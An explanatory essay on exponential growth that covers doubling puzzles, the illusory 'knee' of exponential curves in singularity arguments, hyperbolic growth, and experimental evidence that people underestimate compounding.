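# Why exponential growth looks flat and then abruptly vertical: thresholds and the surprise of crossing them

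## The doubling-yeast puzzle and the arithmetic of doubling

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Savings at compound interest grow this way, and so do bacteria while their food lasts. Such growth has a reputation for staying flat for a long while and then shooting up, even though its percentage rate never changes. Writers have used that reputation to warn about oil, epidemics and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). People often explain this kind of growth with a puzzle.

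Some yeast in a vat doubles in volume every hour. After 24 hours it fills the vat. When was the vat half full?

The vat was half full at hour 23. The yeast doubles every hour and fills the vat at hour 24, so there was half as much of it an hour earlier. At hour 22 the vat was a quarter full, and each earlier hour halves the figure again. The tempting answer, hour 12, wrongly assumes that half the volume takes half the time.

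| Hour | Share of the vat | Percent full |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | all | 100 |
| 23 | 1/2 | 50 |
| 22 | 1/4 | 25 |
| 21 | 1/8 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 1/16 | 6.3 |
| 19 | 1/32 | 3.1 |
| 18 | 1/64 | 1.6 |
| 17 | 1/128 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 1/4,096 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1/16,777,216 | 0.000006 |

Suppose the vat holds 1,000 liters. The yeast starts at about 0.06 milliliters, roughly one drop. Halfway through the day it amounts to a quarter of a liter and would look like a smear at the bottom of the vat. At hour 17 it is still less than eight liters.

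The puzzle is also told about things other than yeast, and most versions have no named author. In a practice question for the GMAT, a business-school admission test, which a forum contributor named Bunuel explains online, yeast cells divide every two minutes and fill a vat in an hour, so the vat is half full at 58 minutes. The question also gives the vat's dimensions, which don't affect the answer. In the New Zealand Listener's *And Still Easier* (1939), a water lily fills one square foot on its first day, doubles daily and covers a lake in 237 days, so it covers half the lake on day 236. Taken literally, the lake would be far wider than the observable universe, which suggests that nothing doubles 236 times. The best-known version is probably the one in *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book by Donella Meadows and colleagues on population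 and resources. There a lily takes 30 days to cover a pond, and the chapter uses the riddle to illustrate the "apparent suddenness" with which exponential growth approaches a fixed limit.

### Doubling time, growth rate and the logarithmic scale

Write N(t) for the amount at time t, N0 for the amount at the start, and T for the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. Then

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

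For the yeast, T is one hour, so after 24 hours the amount is N0 × 2^24, or 16,777,216 times the original drop. Math Insight's *Doubling time and half-life of exponential growth and decay* points out that the definition of a doubling time assumes T is the same whenever one starts measuring. Growth by a constant amount has no fixed doubling time. *The Nature of Exponential Growth* illustrates the difference with a miser. If he hides $10 a year under his mattress, the hoard grows linearly, because the yearly addition doesn't depend on how much is already there. If he invests $100 at 7%, he earns $7 in the first year, $7.49 in the second and more than $8 in the third, because the interest earns interest.

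The same law can be written as N(t) = N0 × e^(kt), where e is about 2.718 and k is the instantaneous growth rate, expressed as a fraction of the current amount per unit of time. Setting the two forms equal gives the doubling time, T = ln 2 / k, or about 0.693 / k. In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, the physicist Albert Bartlett (1978) rounded this to a rule: dividing 70 by the percentage growth per year gives the doubling time in years. At 7% a year a quantity doubles in about 10 years, and at 5% in about 14. The rule works only for small rates. For the yeast, which grows by 100% an hour, it gives a doubling time of 42 minutes instead of an hour. The error comes from using growth over a whole hour, which includes compounding, as if it were the instantaneous rate k, which is 69.3% an hour for the yeast.

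None of this requires fast growth. Hewitt (2020), in *Exponential Growth and Doubling Time*, complains that people and the media use "exponential" to mean "fast." In Hewitt's example, a savings account at 0.5% interest grows exponentially but takes 140 years to double.

Taking base-2 logarithms turns the law into log2 N(t) = log2 N0 + t/T, a straight line that rises by one unit every doubling time. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples rather than equal amounts. The yeast's whole day is therefore a straight line on this scale, and the step from 1/4,096 of the vat to 1/2,048 is as tall as the step from half full to full. On an ordinary scale, the earlier step is too small to see, and the final hour takes up half the height of the chart.

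### From 1% to full

The formula also gives the time a quantity needs to climb from some fraction f of a level to the level itself. Call the level L and the time needed D. The quantity starts at f × L and ends at L, so

f × L × 2^(D/T) = L

Dividing both sides by f × L leaves 2^(D/T) = 1/f, and taking logarithms gives

D = T × log2(1/f)

For f = 1/2 the result is one doubling time, which is the answer to the puzzle. For f = 1/100 it is 6.6 doubling times, or about 6.6 hours, so the vat is less than 1% full for the first 17 hours and 21 minutes, or 72% of the day. It stays below 10% until 3.3 hours before the end.

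A tap that fills the same vat at a steady rate over 24 hours reaches 1% after 14 minutes and half at hour 12. At hour 12 the yeast fills only 1/4,096 of the vat. Someone who assumed it also grew at a steady rate might conclude that filling the whole vat would take 4,096 times 12 hours, or more than five and a half years, but the yeast needs only 12 more hours. Even at hour 23, the same reasoning predicts another 23 hours, although the vat will be full in one.

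The figure of 72% depends on when the clock starts. Had the yeast been doubling for two days instead of one, from a correspondingly smaller speck, the vat would have been under 1% full for 86% of the time. The stretch from 1% to full would still have lasted 6.6 doublings, which is a short time only if the doubling time T is short. For the yeast, it is about 6.6 hours. Bartlett put world population growth in 1975 at 1.9% a year, a doubling time of 36 years. At that rate, growing from 1% of a given level to that level would take about 240 years.

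### The last doubling and the grains on the chessboard

Each doubling adds as much as was already there, so it adds more than all the earlier doublings combined. Between hour 23 and hour 24, the yeast grows by half a vat, which equals the original drop plus all the growth of the first 23 hours.

An old story about the invention of chess illustrates the same fact. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) retells it from the biographical dictionary of Ibn Khallikan, a thirteenth-century scholar. A king offers the inventor any reward he likes. The inventor asks for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on through the sixty-fourth, and the king reproaches him for asking so little. The total is 2^64 − 1 grains, about 18 quintillion, which is more than a thousand times the wheat the world now harvests in a year.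 Bartlett points out that every square takes one grain more than all the squares before it put together. The fourth square takes 8 grains when 7 are already on the board, and the sixth takes 32 when there are 31. The pattern holds to the end because adding 2^(n−1) grains to a total of 2^(n−1) − 1 makes 2^n − 1, which is again one grain fewer than the next square takes.

Bartlett used this to explain President Carter's remark in April 1977 that people had used more oil in each of the 1950s and 1960s than in all previous history. Any steady growth of 7% a year produces this seemingly extraordinary result, because consumption then doubles every ten years and each decade uses about as much as all the time before it.

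### Bartlett's bottle

The most influential version of the yeast puzzle is also Bartlett's. He included it in the 1978 paper, which he turned into a lecture, *Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, and gave more than 1,700 times. He began the lecture with his opinion that humanity's greatest shortcoming is "our inability to understand the exponential function."

One bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00 in the morning. The bacteria divide every minute and the bottle is full at noon, so it is half full at 11:59. Bartlett then asks when an average bacterium would first realize that space was running out, a question the yeast puzzle leaves out. He concedes that there is no unique answer, and asks instead whether anyone would see a problem at 11:55, when the bottle is 1/32 full and about 97% of it is open space.

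Someone had written to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, that population growth in Boulder Valley was no problem because there was 15 times as much open land as developed land. That made the valley 1/16 full, so Bartlett placed it at four minutes to noon. The fraction is right, but each minute in the bottle stands for one doubling time in the valley, and the bottle doesn't show how long that is. At 5% a year, a rate Bartlett uses for the city of Boulder elsewhere in the paper, a doubling takes 14 years, so the four minutes become 56 years. The letter writer was wrong to treat the ratio of open land as a measure of safety, and it would be a similar mistake to treat "four minutes to noon" as a measure of urgency, because both leave out the doubling time.

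Bartlett's bacteria start looking for more room at 11:58, and at 11:59 they find three empty bottles, which quadruples their space. The first bottle is full at noon, two are full at 12:01, and all four are full at 12:02. The three new bottles give them only two more minutes. In general, raising a level m-fold delays the crossing by T × log2(m), where T is the doubling time, so a fourfold increase delays it by two doublings and a tenfold increase by 3.3. An error in estimating the level therefore shifts the date less than one might expect. If the true level is ten times the estimate, the crossing comes only 3.3 doublings late.

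*The Limits to Growth* contains a calculation of the same kind for a real resource. The known reserves of chromium in about 1970 would have lasted 420 years at the current rate of use, but use was growing by 2.6% a year, and at that growth rate they would have lasted 95 years. Five times the reserves would have lasted 154 years, which is only 59 years longer, or a little over two doublings of consumption. These figures apply only if growth continues unchanged, and the book goes on to model how rising prices and substitute metals slow consumption.

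### The argument in four premises

Hewitt concludes from the bottle example that there may be little time between when the effects of exponential growth become noticeable and when they become overwhelming. This claim is about effects and what people notice, neither of which is in the doubling formula.

1. The quantity grows exponentially.
2. Some level of it matters.
3. Its effect is small well below that level and large above it.
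4. Observers judge by the present level or the present effect, and not by the growth rate.

Therefore the crossing of the level surprises them.

A puzzle stipulates the growth and the level, but both are open to dispute in real cases. Exponential growth in a closed system eventually stops or bends into an S-shape, as Teichman and Zamir note, and the level may be hard to pin down. In *The AI Bottle*, a 2026 post on a Duke University blog, Toback applies Bartlett's bottle to AI and blames bad predictions on a habit of confusing "current volume with the growth rate." The post uses the full bottle to mean different things. In one passage AI developers run out of text to train on and electricity to run on, and in another AI displaces human work and thought. AI might reach these levels decades apart or not at all, so a doubling time can't be used to predict a date until someone specifies which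 level is meant.

The conclusion depends mostly on the claim about observers. The owner of the lily pond decides not to worry about the plant until it covers half the water, and so has one day left to act. The letter writer in Boulder looked at how much land was still open. An observer who knew the doubling time and the size of the bacteria's bottle could have calculated at 11:05 that it would be full in 55 minutes, and would not have been surprised at noon. Experiments can test whether people reason like the pond owner, and most of the experimental evidence indicates that they underestimate this kind of growth.

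According to *The Limits to Growth*, real shortages would give more warning than its lily pond suggests. The book calculates that the world could go from plenty of farmland to a serious shortage within about 30 years, roughly one doubling of the population. But the crisis would not take society by surprise, because long before it, food prices would rise and some people would go hungry while there was still land to plow. Yeast in a vat has no comparable early effect, since none of it spills until it reaches the rim.

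## Why an exponential curve has no real turning point

The rim of the vat is a real turning point for the yeast, but the apparent one on a chart of its growth is not. On a linear axis, the curve runs along the bottom for most of the day and turns upward at about hour 20. People call this bend the knee of the curve and often take it for the moment when growth takes off. Patel (2005) objects in a blog post, *singularity is near*, that "Exponential curves do not have knees." The yeast doubles in hour 20 as it does in every other hour, and if the chart ended at hour 12, the knee would appear at about hour 9.

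### The same picture in every window

Suppose someone multiplies an exponential by a constant c. With N0 for the starting amount and T for the doubling time, as before,

c × N0 × 2^(t/T) = N0 × 2^((t + T × log2(c)) / T)

Multiplying an exponential curve by a constant c shifts it earlier by T × log2(c), where T is the doubling time. Making the quantity 1,024 times larger is therefore the same as starting it ten doubling times sooner. Rescaling a chart's vertical axis also multiplies every height by a constant, so it shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. Any two stretches of equal duration look identical when the vertical axis is scaled to the highest value in each.

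Two charts show a quantity that equals 1 in year 0 and doubles every year. One covers years 0 to 20, and the other covers years 20 to 40.

| Years before the right-hand edge | Chart of years 0–20 | Chart of years 20–40 | Height on either chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.05 million | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.07 billion | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 34 billion | 3.1% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 69 billion | 6.3% |
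| 3 | 131,072 | 137 billion | 12.5% |
| 1 | 524,288 | 550 billion | 50% |
| 0 | 1.05 million | 1.1 trillion | 100% |

Without their axis labels, the two charts would look the same. Both seem to turn upward about four years before the end, in year 16 on the first and year 36 on the second. On a single chart of all 40 years, the curve seems to bend at about year 35. If that chart is 10 centimeters tall, the curve at year 16 is only a few nanometers above the bottom.

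Changing only the vertical scale moves the apparent knee of an exponential curve. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) plots one exponential at four vertical scales, and the knee moves from time 70 to time 7. Halving the value at the top of the axis makes the knee appear one doubling time earlier.

### Where the knee falls

To locate the knee exactly, one has to decide what counts as a bend. A natural choice is the point where the curve reaches 45 degrees and begins to climb faster than it moves sideways. Let a square chart cover a length of time S, and let the curve reach the top edge, at value L, just as it reaches the right-hand edge. The quantity grows by N × ln 2 / T per unit of time. Measuring time as a share of the chart's width and N as a share of its height gives

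slope = (S/T) × ln 2 × (N/L)

The slope equals 1, or 45 degrees, when N/L = 1 / ((S/T) × ln 2). Climbing from a fraction f of a level to the level itself takes log2(1/f) doublings, so the knee comes

log2((S/T) × ln 2)

doublings before the right-hand edge. A chart showing 20 doublings has its knee 3.8 doublings from the edge, at 7% of the chart's height. With 10 doublings, the figures are 2.8 and 14%. The formula contains neither the starting amount nor the date, so it makes no difference which 20 doublings the chart shows. For the yeast's 24 doublings it gives 4.1, which puts the knee just before hour 20, when the vat is 6% full.

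A chart showing fewer than 1.44 doublings has no knee because the curve never gets as steep as 45 degrees. Over a short enough period, an exponential looks like a straight line.

Other definitions have the same weakness. The point where the curve bends most sharply comes half a doubling before the 45-degree point on a square chart. Stretching the chart to twice its width without changing its height moves the 45-degree point one doubling later.

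### Kurzweil's knee

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has made the knee part of an argument about technology. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a discussion in the magazine Partisan Review, he said that many areas were reaching it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that both the capacity of information technology and the pace of innovation were "beginning to reach" the knee, which he defined as the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He expected the trend to turn explosive shortly afterward. The book's illustration plots "technology capability" against time and labels the knee, but its axes have numbers without units.

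Nothing in the shape of an exponential curve singles out 2005 or any other year, because the position of the knee depends on where the chart ends. If a chart of 20 doublings ends today, its knee lies 3.8 doublings in the past, and the same would have been true of a chart drawn a century ago. To put the knee at the present, one has to extend the chart 3.8 doublings into the future.

Kevin Kelly made a similar objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006), calling the vertical part of the curve "a traveling mirage." His essay reproduces charts by Philip Winston that extend one curve ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that had looked vertical looks flatter, and a new vertical-looking part appears at the end.

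Kurzweil's case rests partly on steady exponentials and partly on "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. That rate rises continuously. On a logarithmic scale, the curve has the shape of an ordinary exponential on a linear scale, so its knee also moves with the edges of the chart.

In the more recent essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes AI progress without a knee in the curve. He writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve." This is accurate for a steady exponential. At any date, the quantity is about 1,000 times what it was ten doublings earlier and about a thousandth of what it will be ten doublings later. Yet Altman opens the essay by claiming that "the takeoff has started," which doesn't follow from the curve being smooth.

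Kurzweil (2006) gave the knee a more charitable reading in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, his reply to Kelly. He agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but said that its consequences become explosive once it reaches "transformative levels." In his example, the internet's predecessor, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, and only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, which looks the same on a logarithmic scale but had far greater consequences.

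On this reading, the knee is a threshold, a level around which the effects of the quantity change greatly. Redrawing the chart doesn't move the threshold. But a chart of the quantity doesn't show which level matters, to whom, or why, so that needs other evidence. Kurzweil also uses two levels, one where the trend becomes noticeable and one where it transforms society. If the second is 1,000 times the first, they are about ten doublings apart, which takes about a century if the doubling time is ten years.

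*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) tries to base a forecast on the charitable reading, in which the knee is the moment when growth begins to affect society seriously. From American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip and world population, Modis concludes that the knee comes at roughly a tenth of the level where growth stops, leaving at most a 14-fold increase. The forecast is weak because he places the knees by judgment. In the 2006 article he offered two for world population, one in about 1950, at 28% of an expected ceiling of 9 billion, and one three centuries earlier, at 8%. The mathematics also doesn't require a fixed ratio between the level where something starts to matter and the level where it stops growing.

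### Growth that does change pace

Some growth really does speed up or slow down relative to its size. The doubling time shows whether this has happened, because it stays constant only when growth is exponential.

| Kind of growth | Formula | Doubling time | On a linear axis | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | N0 × 2^(t/T) | always T | flat, then steep, with a knee that moves with the chart | straight line |
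| Exponential with a break at time b | N0 × 2^(t/T1) until b, then N(b) × 2^((t−b)/T2) | T1, then T2 | a corner at b, invisible if b is far below the top | two straight lines that meet at b |
| Quadratic | c × t² | 0.41 × t | a gentle upward curve | rises, but less and less steeply |
| Hyperbolic | K / (t0 − t) | half the time left until t0 | flat, then vertical at t0 | bends upward and becomes vertical at t0 |

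A change in the growth rate is the closest thing to a real turning point. If the doubling time falls from two years to one, the line on a logarithmic chart becomes twice as steep at the date of the change, and rescaling the vertical axis doesn't move that date. On a linear chart, a change ten doublings before the end appears at about 0.1% of the chart's height, too low to see.

In quadratic growth, the amount added each period rises by a constant. An essay on fast-growing companies, *The Elephant in the room* (2022), finds this pattern in the revenue of HubSpot, a software company. Revenue rose by $17 million over one four-quarter period, then by $23 million, $28 million and $34 million. Annual growth fell from 60% to about 30%, although the company advertised a compound growth rate of 41% a year, which suggests an exponential. A compound rate uses only the first and last figures, and an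 exponential curve can pass through any two positive figures.

The essay goes further and proposes that high-growth companies generally grow quadratically, but its own examples vary. Slack's users grew quadratically at first and then linearly, while Facebook's grew exponentially for about four years and then roughly linearly for many more. The essay is still persuasive on the narrower point that none of its examples kept a constant doubling time.

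Hyperbolic growth is faster than any exponential. In its simplest form, the amount added per unit of time is proportional to the square of the quantity:

dN/dt = N² / K

The solution is N = K / (t0 − t), where t0 is a fixed date. N doubles whenever the time left until t0 halves. With 64 years left, the next doubling takes 32 years, the one after that takes 16, then 8, and so on. The whole series adds up to 64 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t0, and the formula gives an infinite value on that date.

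In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two millennia. Their formula gives a population of about 179 billion divided by the number of years left before late 2026. The doubling time was then about 30 years. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the formula implied a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025. The predicted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, said the exact day, November 13, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

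Von Foerster's curve fit past population well and kept tracking it into the 1990s. According to Hart (2026), in *News just in*, the population took more than 300 years to double to 1 billion in 1805, but only 121 years to double again. It then doubled to 4 billion in 48 years and to 8 billion in another 48, by 2022. The formula gives roughly 40 billion for that year. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, and Hart cites estimates that the population will peak at 10.3 billion late this century. Von Foerster probably wouldn't have been surprised. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected limits to intervene.

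In mathematics, a date at which growth becomes infinite is a singularity. A steady exponential has no such date, because it is finite at every moment. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge borrowed the word to describe machines that design better machines. Kurzweil accepts that a steady exponential has no mathematical singularity and says he uses the word to refer to the horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outsider can't see.

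Hyperbolic growth plots as a straight line only if both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal one measures the time left until t0, so whoever draws the chart has to choose t0 first. Kurzweil's chart of major events in evolution and technology uses two logarithmic axes and counts time back from the present, which makes the present t0. Kelly objects that a straight line on such a chart always points to a singularity now, and would have pointed to 1800 if someone had drawn it in 1800. Kurzweil replies that it is invalid to extend a line along a logarithmic time axis, and that he meant the chart only to show acceleration.

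### What each axis hides

Early growth is hard to see on a linear axis. In the 20-year example, everything before year 13 lies below 1% of the chart's height. Suppose the quantity had stayed level from year 5 to year 8 and then resumed doubling. It would end up an eighth as large, but with the axis rescaled to fit, the curve would look practically the same. On a logarithmic axis, the pause would appear as a flat step.

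A logarithmic axis hides the absolute size of late growth because every doubling covers the same height. On a logarithmic plot of the Arpanet's growth, an early increase of 10,000 nodes takes up as much height as a later increase of 10 million, so the later growth looks no more dramatic.

The same compression makes a slowdown easy to miss. If a chart 10 centimeters tall covers 20 doublings, a line one centimeter thick covers a fourfold range of values. Modis argues that Kurzweil hid a gentle bend in American economic output by drawing a wide straight band over the data on a logarithmic chart. An S-shaped curve that levels off fitted the same data with about a third of the exponential's error, by a standard statistical measure. Some of that advantage is automatic, because the S-curve has an extra number to adjust.

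Experiments have compared how well readers interpret linear and logarithmic axes, but the choice of measure also affects how growth looks. A sound whose power in watts doubles every minute grows exponentially, yet its level rises by a steady 3 decibels a minute because the decibel scale is logarithmic. AI capability has no agreed unit, so the same progress can look steady on one measure and explosive on another.

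## Do people underestimate exponential growth? The experiments

People misjudge exponential growth even when they see only a row of numbers or a percentage, with no chart axes to mislead them. They tend to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become, an error that psychologists call exponential growth bias and have studied since the 1970s. Much of this research builds on one short experiment about pollution.

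### Five years of pollution figures

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published that experiment in 1975 as *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. As Teichman and Zamir describe it, participants saw an index of air pollution for 1970 to 1974 (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148), either as numbers or as a graph. Some had to predict intuitively the index for 1979, and others had to estimate when it would reach a given level.

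The index is e^x rounded to whole numbers, with x = 1 in the first year. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, a growth rate of 172% a year. After five more years, the index reaches e^10, or 22,026. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, printed the same five numbers with that answer and remarked that many readers would find it hard to believe.

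About 90% of Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants estimated less than half the correct value, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it (about 2,200). The table shows what several ways of continuing the series would produce.

| Way of continuing 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | Value five years later | Share of 22,026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 93 every year, the latest yearly increase | 613 | 3% |
| Let the yearly increase grow by 58 every year, as it last did | 1,483 | 7% |
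| Fit the simplest polynomial (a sum of powers of time) through all five points | 4,353 | 20% |
| Double every year | 4,736 | 22% |
| Multiply by 2.65 every year, the average growth factor of the rounded numbers | about 19,350 | 88% |

Most participants, then, would have done better by doubling the last number five times. But the errors look so large partly because the five missing years contain 7.2 doublings. An answer half the correct value misses one doubling, and an answer a tenth of the correct value misses 3.3. Two-thirds of the participants answered below a tenth, so they allowed for fewer than 3.9 of the 7.2 doublings.

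### A shrunken exponent

Wagenaar and Sagaria summarized the answers in a model with two parameters, which Timmers and Wagenaar restate. Suppose a quantity really grows as e^(bx), where b is the growth rate and x the number of years. Each year then multiplies it by e^b. According to the model, people continue the series as if each year multiplied it by

α × e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the exponent that people take into account, and α is a multiplier they apply regardless of the growth rate. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs.

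In the pollution series b is 1, so the index grows by 172% a year. Someone with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 multiplies by e^0.2, or 1.22, and so expects growth of only 22% a year. This person expects the index to double every three and a half years instead of about every eight months, and predicts a value of about 400 after five years. With the β for graphs, the prediction is only 181.

A larger α makes up for some of the loss. An α of 1.5 raises the prediction from 400 to about 3,050, and an α of 2.23 makes it exactly right. But the correction works only for this series. A person with an α of 2.23 would expect an index that grows by 10% a year to more than double every year. Timmers and Wagenaar report that the better participants differed from the others in α and hardly at all in β. They interpret this to mean that the better participants were more willing to name large numbers but only slightly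 more sensitive to how fast the series was growing.

The formula fits people's answers but doesn't show how they arrive at them. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that people read an exponential series as a polynomial. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, defended the view that they recognize the exponential but misjudge its parameters. Keren considered the underestimation well documented and only the mental process unclear.

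### How much the 1975 study can support

The legal scholar Hanjo Hamann (2022) calls the study "seriously flawed" in *On getting it right by being wrong*, a review in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, and notes that researchers cite it more and more. Hamann wants them to check what they cite so that they don't repeat errors for decades. Hamann also presents the case as a reminder of how easily experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics, and doesn't argue that people handle exponential growth well.

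Some weak points of the task can be checked from the five numbers alone, without Hamann's review. The most serious is that five numbers don't determine a curve. The polynomial in the table passes through all five exactly, yet a participant who followed it would answer 4,353 and count among the 90% who fell below half the correct value. That participant's arithmetic would be correct, but they would have assumed a different rule for continuing the series.

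The scoring also magnifies small errors in the yearly growth factor. The true factor is 2.72, but a participant who uses one below 2.37 will give an answer below half of 22,026. An answer below a tenth requires a factor below 1.72. The share of answers below a tenth is therefore much better evidence of serious misjudgment than the share below half, even though the latter figure, 90%, is more striking.

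An air pollution index is also unlikely to grow 49-fold in four years and then another 149-fold in the next five. A participant who answered 2,000 might have understood the series and expected governments or physical limits to slow the growth. And since the task asked for intuitive estimates, it can't show how people would answer if they had a calculator and a reason to use it.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, tested 128 psychology undergraduates at Leiden on similar series. They dealt with part of this by telling the students to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited." The students had 20 seconds for each problem. If the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 is continued for four more steps, the exponential gives about 8,100 and the simplest polynomial gives 2,625. The parameters that best fit the students' answers,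 an α of 1.22 and a β of 0.07, imply a typical answer of about 435, which is only a sixth of even the polynomial's value.

The 1975 result partly holds up under the same comparison. If the polynomial's 4,353 were the right answer, two-thirds of the participants would still have given barely half of it or less. So most participants guessed too low by either standard, at least when guessing quickly about steep series. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because they depend on treating 22,026 as the only correct answer. Wagenaar and Timmers's experiment also came from the same research group and used nearly the same material, so it isn't independent confirmation.

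### Half a lake of lily pads

The lily-pond riddle states the rule of growth, so the curve is fully determined. In 2005 the psychologist Shane Frederick included a version in the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The correct answer is 47 days, and the tempting one is 24. On day 24 the lilies cover one part in 16.8 million of the lake, the same fraction that the first drop of yeast filled of the vat.

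*Cognitive Reflection Test* (Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, 2015) combined 118 studies from 21 countries. Among the 41,004 people with results for each question, 48% solved the lily-pad question, compared with 32% for the test's best-known question, about the prices of a bat and a ball. The other 52% gave either the tempting answer, 24, or some other wrong number, so at most 52% answered 24.

The participants weren't a random sample of any population. The data came from researchers who replied to a request, and about 42% of the participants were university students. Some participants may also have seen the questions before, since the test had become popular and the answers are easy to find online.

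The evidence that haste causes the wrong answers is weak. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that paying people for correct answers didn't improve their scores on the test. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 British undergraduates and found only a weak correlation between time taken and score. They argue that the test partly measures skill with numbers, and that some people think hard about a question and still get it wrong.

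The item also tests something narrower than exponential growth bias. A person who answers 24 has treated the growth as steady, but reaching the correct answer, 47, only requires undoing one doubling. Answering 47 doesn't show that someone could say how many lilies there will be after ten more days, or would have worried about the lake on day 40.

### Guessing the size of an epidemic

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked participants to forecast how far an infectious disease would spread. They stated the growth rate, so participants didn't have to guess which curve to continue. The correct answers correspond to an outbreak that begins with 974 cases and grows for 30 days.

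At 9% a day, the outbreak reaches 12,923 cases. The median estimate was 5,000, and 65% of the 116 people who answered guessed too low. At 26% a day, it reaches 999,253 cases, but the median estimate was only 15,000, and 90% guessed too low.

Both medians are fairly close to what linear growth would give. An outbreak that adds 26% of the original 974 cases every day reaches about 8,600 after 30 days, and one that adds 9% reaches about 3,600. The median participant allowed for some compounding, but at the faster rate this made little difference. Exponential growth would produce 15,000 cases in 30 days at a rate of about 9.5% a day, roughly a third of the rate in the question.

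Schonger and Sele also asked participants how many cases slowing the spread from 26% to 9% a day would prevent. The correct answer is 986,330. The median answer was 8,600, and 94% of participants guessed too low. This follows from the first error, because someone who expects 15,000 cases without measures can't believe that the measures will prevent more than 15,000.

The experiment is independent of the 1975 data, and its 90% happens to match the older figure. At 9% a day, however, about a third of the participants did not underestimate the growth, and that share was larger when the question gave a doubling time instead of a percentage. The bias is common, but its frequency depends on the growth rate and how the question describes it.

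### Compound interest and the people who ignore it

Experiments on compound interest test the same understanding at much lower growth rates, over the decades people spend saving for retirement. McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, asked people to estimate how savings would grow over 40 years. Most expected linear growth and so grossly underestimated the final balance.

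Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measured how far each person neglects compounding. They imagine that a biased saver splits the interest into two parts, one that earns further interest and one that doesn't. If a is the saver's accuracy, r the yearly interest rate and n the number of years, the saver believes that one dollar will grow to

(1 + a × r)^n + (1 − a) × r × n

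The formula gives ordinary compound interest when accuracy is 1 and becomes 1 + r × n, which is straight-line growth, when accuracy is 0. If someone invests $1,000 at 7% for 40 years, the account will hold about $14,970. A person with an accuracy of 0 expects $3,800, and one with an accuracy of 0.6 expects about $6,300.

Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample of the US population ten questions about the relative value of two assets and paid participants for accuracy. Participants worked online and could use a financial calculator or ask a friend. Even so, about a third had an estimated accuracy of 0, meaning they ignored compounding altogether. The median was 0.6, and 96% scored below 1. The 96% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem because it includes people who were only slightly off, and Levy and Tasoff acknowledge considerable measurement error in the scores. The scores of 0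 are harder to attribute to small mistakes or measurement error.

Accuracy was unrelated to age or education, so neither schooling nor years of handling money seems to remove the bias. Three-quarters of the sample got a single period of interest exactly right, and the difficulty began when interest earned interest. Wagenaar and Sagaria's model instead implies that people go wrong from the first step.

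When Levy and Tasoff asked about a savings account with regular deposits, a third of the answers were lower than the total deposited. Exponential growth bias can't explain these answers, because even someone who expects linear growth expects some growth. In experiments that use regular deposits, researchers may therefore mistake poor addition for poor understanding of compounding.

### From misjudgment to behavior

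People who misjudge compound interest might still save sensibly, out of habit or on someone's advice. The evidence on whether the bias affects their finances is mostly correlational.

Levy and Tasoff's theory gives two reasons to expect the bias to reduce saving. A biased saver underestimates what money put aside today will buy later, so saving seems less worthwhile. He also overestimates the present value of his future income. At 7% interest, $1,000 due in 40 years is worth $67 today, but someone who ignores compounding would value it at $263. A person who feels richer than he is will tend to spend more now.

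For borrowers, the error grows with the number of times interest compounds. Suppose someone borrows $100 at 15% interest every two weeks and rolls the loan over for a year without paying anything. A borrower who ignores compounding expects to owe $490, but the actual debt is about $3,790. Levy and Tasoff suggest that such mistakes help explain why people accept payday loans, some of which have annual rates above 3,000%. Other researchers had attributed this borrowing to extreme impatience.

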